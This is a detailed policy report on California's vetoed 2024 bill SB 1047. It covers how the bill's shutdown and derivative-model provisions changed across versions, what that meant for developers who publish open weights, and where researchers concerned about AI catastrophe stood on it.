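# Open-weight models and the split among researchers worried about AI catastrophe over California's SB 1047

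## What SB 1047 proposed and whom it divided

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required companies that build the most expensive AI models to check them for catastrophic dangers, such as help in making a biological weapon, and to take precautions before releasing them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

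Trade associations, venture capital firms and researchers who thought AI catastrophe far-fetched opposed the bill. It also divided people who took the risk seriously. Some of them valued publishing models for anyone to download and modify, which seemed hard to reconcile with two of the bill's provisions. A developer had to be able to shut its model down, and it kept some responsibility for copies that other people had modified.

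### Model weights, open release and fine-tuning

A trained language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them on a vast amount of text until the model predicts text well. The bill's final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. A model is distinct from the product that people see. For example, ChatGPT is an application, as Jeremy Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) explains, and the model underneath it at that time was GPT-4o.

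A company can offer a model without releasing its weights. OpenAI, for example, keeps ChatGPT's weights on computers it controls. Users send questions to those computers and receive only the answers, so OpenAI can watch for misuse, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Anyone can then download them, run the model on other machines and alter it, and the developer has no technical means of recalling a copy. Meta released Llama 3.1 this way. The training data and code may stay private, so "open-weight" is more exact than "open source", although most people in the debate said "open source" and meant roughly the same thing. The loose usage mattered legally because the June text of the bill defined an open-source model as one that people could freely modify and redistribute. Mozilla (2024), in a joint letter to Wiener with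 EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations central to open AI development, objected that this definition excluded many developers because they publish their models with some legal or technical limits.

Legislative staff described the benefits and risks of open release in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, but they can also easily alter it for harmful purposes. A closed model is harder to abuse, but also harder for independent experts to inspect. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported in July 2024 that many startups and academic researchers build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own.

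Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, changes the model's weights but usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The Assembly committee's staff cited leaked specifications, which they warned might not be reliable, that put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first figure is 65 million times the second. The comparison concerns any visible change in behaviour, so it does not establish how much fine-tuning would make a safe model dangerous.

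Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but research has found that fine-tuning easily removes such refusals. When a model stays on a company's servers, the company can inspect any fine-tuning done there. Once the weights are public, Meta probably cannot stop anyone from fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, as Understanding AI noted. A rule about modified copies is therefore a much greater burden for a developer that publishes weights than for one that keeps them private.

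### What the bill required, and of which models

Under the final text, before training a covered model (one large enough to fall under the bill), a developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions for such things as trade secrets. Before using the model commercially or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on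 critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a loosely supervised model that would be a serious crime if a human did it, and other harms of similar gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and with computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A separate, lower threshold applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

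The cost test was a late addition. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed in April covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model with similar performance on common benchmarks. As algorithms improved, smaller and cheaper models would have come under the bill every year. In June, Wiener dropped the performance test and added a $100 million cost threshold. This had the opposite effect, because as computing got cheaper, developers could have trained more and more powerful models without spending enough to be covered. Understanding AI pointed out that this should have troubled anyone who feared powerful models, since the danger depends on what a model can do rather than what it cost.

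No model was known to meet the bill's tests in 2024. In June the Assembly committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold. But the gap was closing. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, 38 per cent of the threshold. Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 operations then cost about $100 million, which would put the run at about $38 million. A successor could plausibly have crossed both the computing and cost thresholds, and Meta was the company most likely to publish such a model's weights. The argument about open weights therefore concerned the next generation of models or the one after it.

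### From introduction to veto

The votes below come from *Votes* (2024) by LegiScan, which tracks state legislation. The dates of the printed texts come from LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) and the committee analyses.

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 5 June | Amended text, with the $100 million test and without the performance test |
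| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it, 8–0, with changes that narrow the shutdown duty; the new text is dated 20 June |
| 2 July | A second Assembly committee approves it, 9–1; the new text is dated 3 July |
| 15 August | Wiener's last large set of amendments, including a $10 million floor for fine-tuning; new texts follow on 19 and 22 August |
| End of August | Both houses pass the final text |
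| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Every published opinion of SB 1047 addresses one of these versions, so judging a complaint against a later text can easily be unfair to whoever made it. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, for example, criticized the performance test that was removed in June. Mozilla and its partners wrote on 8 August, a week before the amendments that the sponsors described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protecting open source.

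### Who was worried, and where they stood

Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, thought that reducing the fight to a clash between "doomers", who want guardrails against extinction, and "accelerationists", who want no brakes, did not do justice to the issues. That division doesn't help explain the dispute over open weights, because it leaves out people who fear catastrophe and still want developers to publish their models.

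In this report, a concerned researcher is someone who has said publicly that advanced AI could cause mass harm, whatever their view of SB 1047. Signing a public statement counts, but having a particular employer, source of funding or reputation does not. The Center for AI Safety published one such statement in May 2023, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This definition misses people who were worried but never said so in public.

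Many concerned researchers favoured the bill. Hinton and Bengio wrote to the state's leaders on 7 August with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) says they are "deeply concerned about the severe risks" of the next generation of AI and calls the bill the bare minimum. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team charged with controlling future, more capable systems, signed a supporting statement in September, along with employees of several AI companies. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes its warning about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. AI safety research groups, among them Redwood Research and FAR AI, had registered their support with the Assembly committee by June. Support does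 not prove concern, though, since the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* says its signatories held differing views of the risks and still wanted the bill signed.

Other researchers opposed the bill because they doubted the danger. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, writing that the bill would have hurt innovation "without making anyone safer". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. Both men also defended open models, but because they thought catastrophe unlikely, they had little to weigh against the benefits of openness.

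The clearest examples of the dispute are people who feared an AI catastrophe but opposed the bill, or wanted it changed, because of open weights. Few such people are on record, and they are hard to document. Several people who seem to belong in this group do not quite fit.

Among organisations, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face came closest to voicing a fear of catastrophe while criticising the bill. In their letter, they supported its goals, which is weaker than stating a fear of the harms it was meant to prevent, and asked for significant changes to protect open-source developers. They did not write that they feared mass harm, and they asked regulators to relax the rules as AI "proves not to cause 'critical harms'", which is closer to doubt. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that the aim of making developers more accountable matched the company's earlier positions,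 but he complained that the drafting overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers. Howard similarly approved of the bill's purpose, calling its intent "commendable" in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), but raised serious concerns about its effect on open-source developers.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, is even harder to classify. She argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development", according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), but this objection doesn't show how likely she thought a catastrophe was. Bengio (2024) replied to her in *Fortune* as a colleague he respected. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expressed concern about catastrophe by signing the 2023 statement on extinction. He withheld his support for the bill in June 2024 because he wanted the industry to agree on its own safety policies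 before the state legislated, not because of open weights.

Some individuals had mixed views of the bill. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer, is not a researcher, but he has a large following among people who worry about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he backed the bill, as Bengio and Hinton did, but thought its wording on modified copies needed clarifying. He accepted that the law would one day stop companies from publishing the weights of models able to help build a nuclear weapon. "Sounds . . . good?" he wrote, and then wondered whether that would mean the end of cutting-edge open models.

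## The duty to shut a model down, and copies already downloaded

The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, using what critics called a kill switch. Critics objected mainly on behalf of developers who publish weights. Whether the duty covered copies already downloaded depended on a definition that lawmakers rewrote on 5 June, on 20 June and again in August.

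### What the duty required

SB 1047 required a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Separately, the developer's safety and security protocol had to describe the conditions under which it would do so. Since the developer also had to follow the protocol as written, a company that ignored its own conditions would have broken the law.

The bill as introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also let judges order a full shutdown or, in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the deletion of a model and its weights. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), allowed injunctions in general but did not mention shutdown or deletion orders. It also required a developer shutting a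 model down to consider, as appropriate, whether this might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The February version of the bill exempted a covered model from the duty if its developer could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability (roughly, the power to make mass casualties or similar harm much easier to cause) or might come close to having one. An April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed this the "limited duty exemption". The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that includes Meta and IBM, doubted that any model would qualify. It complained that developers had to decide before training, and that a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The first complaint was overstated, because a developer could also claim the exemption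 after testing the finished model. But the fine-tuning rule was a real obstacle for anyone publishing weights. The Assembly privacy committee abolished the exemption in June, and the duty then applied to every covered model.

### Three copies under four definitions

Suppose a company trains a covered model and runs one copy on its own servers. It licenses a second copy through a negotiated contract to a cloud company that sells access to it. The developer then publishes the weights under standard terms, and a stranger downloads a third copy to a home computer.

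In February, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including machines that somebody else provided remotely by agreement, such as rented servers. The bill defined "a person" to include any individual, company or private association, which left unclear whose computers counted. If the phrase meant anyone at all, the developer had to be able to stop all three copies, but it could not stop the one on the stranger's computer. If it meant whoever was carrying out the shutdown, the developer was responsible only for machines that it held or rented.

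The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". A nonderivative model developer meant the original developer, and the rest covered operators of very large groups of linked machines, such as a big cloud company. The new text also excluded any model obtained under a licence that was "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and was not separately negotiated. Published weights usually come with such a licence, since anyone who accepts the terms can have the model.

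The stranger's copy was now outside the definition for two reasons. The stranger was neither the developer nor a cluster operator, and had accepted a standard licence. If the stranger had run the model on rented cloud machines, which a cluster operator does possess, only the licence exclusion would have kept the copy outside the definition. The cloud company's own copy stayed inside because the company had negotiated its licence. Read literally, the bill required the developer to be able to stop that copy too, perhaps through a contract obliging the cloud company to switch it off on request.

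The exclusion was clumsily worded. It did not mention downloading or publishing weights, and users of a hosted chatbot also accept standard terms that they cannot negotiate. Read literally, it might have let a developer run a public service that it could not shut down, which nobody can have intended.

The Assembly privacy committee then simplified the definition, and its wording of 20 June was still in the California Legislature's text of 3 July. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, a covered model, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The new wording dropped the licence exclusion. The bill by then counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the stranger's copy seemed to be exempt because the developer did not control it. But the copy was also a covered model in the ordinary sense, and the words "a covered model" carried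 no condition about control. Because of the phrase "any of", a developer might also have claimed to comply by being able to stop only the training run.

The August amendments fixed both faults. In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping "all of the following": the training, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all derivatives controlled by a developer. The stranger's copy was clearly not covered. Whether the cloud company's copy was covered now depended on who controlled it, and the bill did not define control. The developer probably controlled the copy if it kept a right to suspend the service, but probably not if it had handed the weights over for good. In that second case, the developer no longer had to be able to stop a copy that the June text would have covered.

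| Text | Developer's own copy | Cloud company's licensed copy | Stranger's downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, with the same words still in the text of 16 May | Developer must be able to stop it, unless exempt | Yes if "a person" means anyone; otherwise no | Yes if "a person" means anyone; otherwise no |
| 5 June | Same | Yes, because the licence was negotiated | No |
| 20 June and 3 July | Developer must be able to stop it | Unclear | Unclear, though the committee meant to exclude it |
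| Final text, August | Developer must be able to stop it | Only if the developer still controls it | No |

Cloud companies had a separate duty when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The February text required them to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The final text required them to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. That might have covered a stranger running a downloaded model on an enormous rented cluster, but it would not have covered most people with a copy, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

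### The objections and the texts they addressed

The AI Alliance's undated statement against the bill mentions the limited duty exemption, which first appeared in April, and the performance test, which Wiener dropped on 5 June. It therefore addressed a version that still contained the words "a person". The Alliance argued that developers by design lose control of a model once a third party downloads it, and that legislators should understand how a shutdown could work for open models before requiring one. It asked them to limit developers' obligations to cases "where developers have control". The final bill limited the shutdown duty in almost exactly that way.

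Wiener (2024) replied to such complaints in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* on 20 May, while the old wording was still in the bill. He wrote that the requirement applied only while a model remained in the original developer's possession, "not after they have been open sourced", and that his office had deliberately drafted it so that open-source developers could comply. This settles what he intended, but courts and company lawyers start from the words of a statute, and "a person" does not clearly mean the original developer. The 5 June text added the developer to the definition.

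MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, written that week, described the licence exclusion as an answer to the worry that only closed models could ever meet the shutdown requirement. But the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and "altogether insufficient". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, quoted this complaint when explaining why the definition needed rewriting. The staff wrote that under the new version, a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, without changing the model itself. They said open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

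The staff's explanation was clearer than the definition they had written, which matters for judging the two best-known objections, both made in August. Li (2024) published *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* in *Fortune* on 6 August. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener the next day (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Both were responding to the 3 July text, which used the phrase "a covered model" without qualification.

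Li argued that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI, since developers cannot control a model after releasing it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often warns about AI's dangers, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (27 September 2024) found it ambiguous whether Li had misrepresented the bill. The June amendment had already limited the duty for derivatives to those under a developer's control, but the bill's phrase "a covered model" had no such limit and seemed to include models that a developer had published.

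That verdict is fair, although the text weighed against Li's reading. Derivatives expressly included unmodified copies, and the duty to shut down derivatives applied only to those that a developer controlled. The drafters would have had no reason for that limit if "a covered model" already included every released copy, so the term more naturally meant the original. But a company about to publish weights that had taken $100 million of computing power to train would not want to rely on that inference, and Li was right that nobody could comply with the other reading. Brookings was less justified in saying that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control, because until 5 June the definition referred to control by "a person". The August amendments then removed the basis for Li's objection. By September, according to Carnegie Endowment, Wiener was citing the words "controlled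 by the developer" in response to the open-source community's concerns.

Lofgren's main worry about kill switches was that they "would decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models", because no entrepreneur would build on a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". Li similarly feared that the possibility of a shutdown would make developers more hesitant to contribute, according to the summary of her essay in heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*. Lofgren accepted that the dangers of open models might justify such a precaution, but she thought the evidence so far suggested otherwise.

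This argument is weaker than the one about impossibility and hard to reconcile with it. If a developer cannot reach downloaded copies, it cannot shut down the one a startup is using. A startup that pays for access to a hosted model does face that risk, but it would face it without SB 1047, because the company running the servers can already withdraw the model at any time. The bill might have made shutdowns a little more predictable, since developers would have had to publish a protocol, subject to redactions, describing the conditions under which they would shut a model down.

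Lofgren's fear makes more sense if the law would have pushed developers to build a remote switch into the weights they published, or deterred them from publishing at all. The committee's staff had answered the first possibility in June. The second was plausible under the July text, because a cautious developer might have decided it could not publish and still comply. The August text removed that reason for withholding weights, but developers could still fear liability for what other people did with a model, a concern Lofgren raised in the same letter.

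### The copies that nobody could stop

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and its dangers and wanted a stronger bill, had the opposite complaint. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, his response to the 5 June text, he agreed with Wiener about what the definition meant. He had always read the bill as excusing developers from shutting down copies in other people's hands, and he counted the new wording among the good clarifications. But the exemption meant that a model with published weights could not be shut down, and he wrote that such models "cannot comply with the actual safety need this is trying to address". He saw the same gap in the reporting of safety incidents, where developers were also responsible only for models under their control. In his view, open-weight developers had received an exception that undermined the bill's purpose, yet kept complaining about the requirement.

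He was right about the effect. A company that published its weights had to be able to stop only the copies it still controlled, however many others might be running elsewhere, while a company that kept its weights private had to be able to stop every copy it ran. Wiener did not dispute this. In his May letter he offered it as reassurance, calling the provision "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers".

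The final text left a similar gap for theft. If someone stole a closed developer's weights, the developer would not have had to be able to shut down the stolen copy, because it no longer controlled that copy. It would still have had to guard against theft and report it.

It is much harder to say what the bill should have done instead. No developer could have met a duty to be able to stop every copy, so such a duty would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models. Wiener had promised not to ban open source. A shutdown switch inside the weights would not have worked either, because anyone who has the weights can alter them. Mowshowitz did not propose extending the duty in his post. If release cannot be undone, a dangerous open-weight model can be reliably stopped only before its developer publishes it, and the shutdown clause did not govern when publication was allowed.

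## Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

Other duties in SB 1047 did govern publication, and they required a developer to consider not only its own model but also copies that other people would make and modify, which the bill called derivatives. The definition of a derivative therefore determined how much responsibility a company that published its weights had for what other people did to them. Lawmakers rewrote the definition on 5 June, on 20 June and in August, aiming to free publishers from responsibility for other people's large changes but keep them responsible for small ones. The final wording may not have achieved the second aim.

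### Everything that was not independently trained

The February text of SB 1047 counted any copy of an AI model, modified or not, as a derivative, along with any combination of a model and other software. The only exception was an "entirely independently trained" model. A copy remained a derivative no matter how much someone changed it, because it had started from somebody else's weights.

The main duties fell on the developer of the original model, and people who made derivatives had few. Unless its model qualified for an exemption, the developer needed reasonable safeguards before release to prevent anyone from causing a critical harm with the model or a derivative, or from using the model to create a derivative that caused one. The developer also had to set reasonable requirements for people who made derivatives, presumably through its licence. It could not release the model if an unreasonable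 risk remained that someone could cause a critical harm with the dangerous abilities of the model or a derivative.

An early version of SB 1047 looked like good news for people who build on open models. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, a supporter's commentary on it, pointed out that most open models were derivatives with "no requirements at all". Anyone who started from Meta's largest Llama 3 model could leave the safety question to Meta.

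This was the problem for Meta. The AI Alliance, which had complained that developers lose control of models once people download them, objected that developers would still bear some responsibility for whatever others made from them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described opponents' prediction that companies like Meta would close their models to limit their liability, leaving startups with nothing to build on.

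The February definition also had a strange result that bothered the bill's supporters. Suppose one company publishes a covered model and another uses it as the starting point for a training run ten times as large. Most of the new model's abilities would come from the second company's training, but it would still count as a derivative of the first company's model because it was not trained entirely independently. Mowshowitz called this the biggest issue with the early text, because anyone who released weights could have been "potentially fully liable" for unrelated models that others trained on top of theirs.

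Under a literal reading of the definition, the second company could also have avoided the bill's main duties. Those duties applied only to covered models that were not derivatives, and its enormous new model would have counted as a derivative. If the company had started from an open model too small for the bill to cover, nobody would have had those duties.

### A quarter of the original computing power

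At a town hall on 30 May, Wiener promised to change the bill so that developers would not be liable for the effects of a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, according to *Wiener*, a report by the newsletter Transformer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, set the threshold at 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. A model fine-tuned with more than that no longer counted as a derivative.

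To apply this rule, a fine-tuner needed to know how much computing power training the original model had taken, which companies often keep secret. The new text therefore required developers that allowed fine-tuning to give others enough information to tell whether they had reached the threshold. In practice, as Mowshowitz put it, developers would have to disclose the total "so we can divide by four".

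Mowshowitz had suggested a similar rule. He reasoned that a developer who had done most of the work should bear the consequences, and that responsibility should pass to the fine-tuner only if the fine-tuner had contributed a substantial share. He accepted that the exact percentage was negotiable, but he strongly rejected the view that any fine-tuning at all should end the original developer's responsibility. He argued that open-weight developers would then never be responsible for anything, because they could easily add safety precautions that anyone could trivially undo.

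The 25 percent rule did little to address the AI Alliance's complaint about control. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so a copy altered this way still counted as a derivative, as it had in February. The rule mostly helped in the rarer case where a company trained a very different model on top of a published one.

The 5 June text also made clear when a model stopped being a derivative, but it did not clearly make the fine-tuner responsible from then on. The fine-tuned model was a covered model only if it met the ordinary computing and cost tests. If the original training counted towards those tests, the fine-tuner took on all the duties that came with a covered model. If only the fine-tuner's own operations counted, the original developer could stop being responsible for a model without anyone else becoming responsible. Mowshowitz assumed that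 responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner, which was surely the intention.

### A fixed threshold, then a price floor

The percentage lasted about two weeks. The Assembly privacy committee's amendments, printed on 20 June, replaced it with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the size of the original. Under the new wording, fine-tuning a covered model with at least that much computing power created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. This closed the gap in the 5 June text. It also spared fine-tuners from having to know how the original had been trained, except that they still needed to know whether it was a covered model. (The European Union later chose a proportion again, one third.)

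SB 1047 classified a copy fine-tuned below the threshold as a "covered model derivative", along with unmodified copies, copies modified in other ways, and copies combined with other software.

The committee closed another loophole at the same time. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties, even if the original developer owned them. A company could therefore have trained a model, copied it to different machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. This helped make the bill coherent, but the June amendments also stated a publisher's responsibility for lightly modified copies more firmly than before.

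The committee's own staff noted that the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was nearly a third of the 10^26 that a covered model needed, and that the original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety through any amount of fine-tuning up to that threshold. "It is not clear that this is possible," they wrote, citing evidence that a few hundred thousand tokens can change a model's behaviour. They suggested that the state agency could use its power to adjust the threshold from 2027, as researchers learned how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model dangerous.

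The agency's power to adjust the threshold raised two worries. Lowering it too far would turn ordinary startups that fine-tuned a covered model into regulated developers, while raising it too far would make publishers answer for models that other people had largely remade. Mowshowitz discussed both in his *Guide to SB 1047*, written after the August amendments. He thought the second mattered little in practice, because a court was unlikely to find that the original developer had materially enabled harm caused by a model someone else had transformed.

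The August amendments addressed the first fear. Fine-tuning now created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at market prices. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained that anyone who spent less would not be a developer and would have no obligations. No agency could change the $10 million figure or the $100 million test.

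Calvin also described a problem peculiar to open models. A new user may not know how much fine-tuning others did before the user downloaded the model. If all the earlier work counted, a small company could have crossed the threshold unknowingly. The August text therefore gave duties only to a person who carried out the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning. One objection was that several companies could split a large run between them. Calvin and Mowshowitz both replied that courts would see through a coordinated attempt at evasion.

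That reply does not cover people who build on one another's work without coordinating. Suppose three unconnected groups fine-tune a published model in turn, each using 2 × 10^25 operations. Together they use twice the threshold of 3 × 10^25, but none of them is a developer. It is unclear whether the publisher would still have been responsible for the result, because the definition of a derivative covered only fine-tuning up to that threshold and did not specify whether to add the runs together.

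Critics who spoke for publishers saw no help in the $10 million floor, because it protected the people who fine-tune models. When those people were not responsible for a model, the original developer usually still was, by design. A publisher could not have passed the burden on through its licence either, because the bill's final text voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation onto someone in exchange for access to the developer's products.

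A lower threshold would have relieved publishers of responsibility for more fine-tuned copies, but few people on either side wanted the consequences. Either a student or startup that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning would have become a regulated developer, with audits and a published safety protocol, or nobody would have been responsible for the modified copy. The bill instead left responsibility with a company that could afford to train a $100 million model. That is a reasonable choice if the company can reduce the danger before release. If it can't, the threshold matters much less than what the law requires the company to do, which depended on the bill's duty of care.

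### One model and three fine-tunes

A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations shows how much the changes mattered. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, roughly estimated in early 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older type of chip. Mowshowitz cited both figures. At the lower one, the model costs $140 million, so it is a covered model under every version of the bill.

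The developer publishes the weights, and three strangers fine-tune them. The first spends $200,000 on about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, or 0.14 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. The second spends $12 million on about 1.7 × 10^25 operations (9 percent), and the third spends $25 million on about 3.6 × 10^25 (18 percent). The table shows which party's duties under the bill extended to each copy. That party would not automatically have been liable for harm.

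| Text | $200,000 fine-tune | $12 million fine-tune | $25 million fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer |
| 5 June | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer |
| 20 June and 3 July | Original developer | Original developer | Fine-tuner |
| Final text, as its sponsors described it | Original developer | Original developer | Fine-tuner |
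| Final text, read literally | Not on the list of derivatives as a fine-tune | Original developer | Fine-tuner |

The 25 percent rule changes nothing here, because the threshold for this model would have been 5 × 10^25 operations, costing $35 million, and even the largest of the three fine-tunes falls short. The rule also became less favorable to publishers as models grew. Someone fine-tuning a model trained with 10^27 operations would have had to spend $175 million before the original developer stopped being responsible.

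At Clark's price, enough computing power to reach the fixed threshold costs $21 million, however large the original model is, so responsibility for the $25 million fine-tune passes to the person who made it. The fixed threshold was an improvement for publishers because, at that price, it ended their responsibility sooner for every covered model. Even the cheapest covered model costs $100 million, and a quarter of its computing power costs $25 million.

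The $10 million floor has no effect on the example, because anyone who reaches 3 × 10^25 operations has spent $21 million. The floor would have mattered only once 10^26 operations cost less than about $33 million, which Mowshowitz expected to happen by January 2027. If 10^26 operations cost $20 million, a company could use 4 × 10^25 operations for $8 million and would have been a regulated developer under the June text but not under the August one.

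A $200,000 fine-tune is the kind that matters most to the dispute over open weights, because it is more than enough to remove a model's refusals and many individuals and small groups could afford it. Until August, every version of the bill treated the resulting copy as a derivative of the original, and the final text was meant to do the same.

### The clause that seems to omit cheap fine-tunes

The problem is in section 22602(f)(3) of the enrolled bill, the version that went to the governor, published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). This paragraph counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations and its cost, as the developer reasonably assesses it, "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, the paragraph covers the $12 million copy but not the $200,000 one.

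The July text did not have this problem. Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024), a law firm's summary of it, described derivatives as including covered models fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. The problem arose when the August drafters added the $10 million floor, using nearly identical words about cost in the definitions of a covered model and a derivative. In the first, "exceeds" sets a minimum, as they intended. In the second, the same word excludes copies below the threshold, which they meant to include. They most likely copied the phrase without reversing it.

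Changing "exceeds" to "does not exceed" would not have fixed the paragraph, because it would then have left out the $12 million copy, which uses too few operations to be a new covered model. The paragraph also omits copies whose fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost less than $10 million. Those copies would have become possible as prices fell, and they were not covered models either. The definition of a derivative needed to include any copy whose fine-tuning fell below either threshold.

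The sponsors evidently intended a broader definition. Their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which includes the $200,000 fine-tune. Mowshowitz, who read the whole bill for his guide, likewise concluded that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. He did not mention that the bill's definition of a derivative seemed to exclude them.

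Lawyers outside the campaign did not raise the problem either. National Law Review gave the thresholds for a fine-tuned model to become a covered model and otherwise referred to "any derivative". On Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, lawyers wrote that fine-tuned derivatives had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. They got the cost condition right but turned the limit on operations into a minimum, which is the test for a new covered model. They also listed modified copies in general as derivatives, which would include cheaply fine-tuned ones. The literal interpretation is therefore based on the statute's wording, not on an objection from these commentators.

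A court would probably have resisted the literal reading. Commercial chatbots are themselves fine-tuned versions of a base model, and developers can do that fine-tuning for far less than $10 million. Under that reading, a developer could argue that its own product was neither the covered model it had trained nor a derivative, which would have brought back the kind of loophole that the Assembly committee closed in June. Courts are usually reluctant to read a statute in a way that defeats its purpose, and the bill instructed them to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

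A cheap fine-tune might also have counted as a derivative under another part of the definition, which included any copy of a covered model combined with other software and set no minimum cost. Putting the fine-tuned copy into an application might have been enough. A court could even have decided that the copy was itself a covered model, since its training from the beginning had met both tests for one. But every model needs some software to run, so a broad reading of "combined" would make the fine-tuning limits pointless, and treating each copy as a covered model would leave little reason to define derivatives separately.

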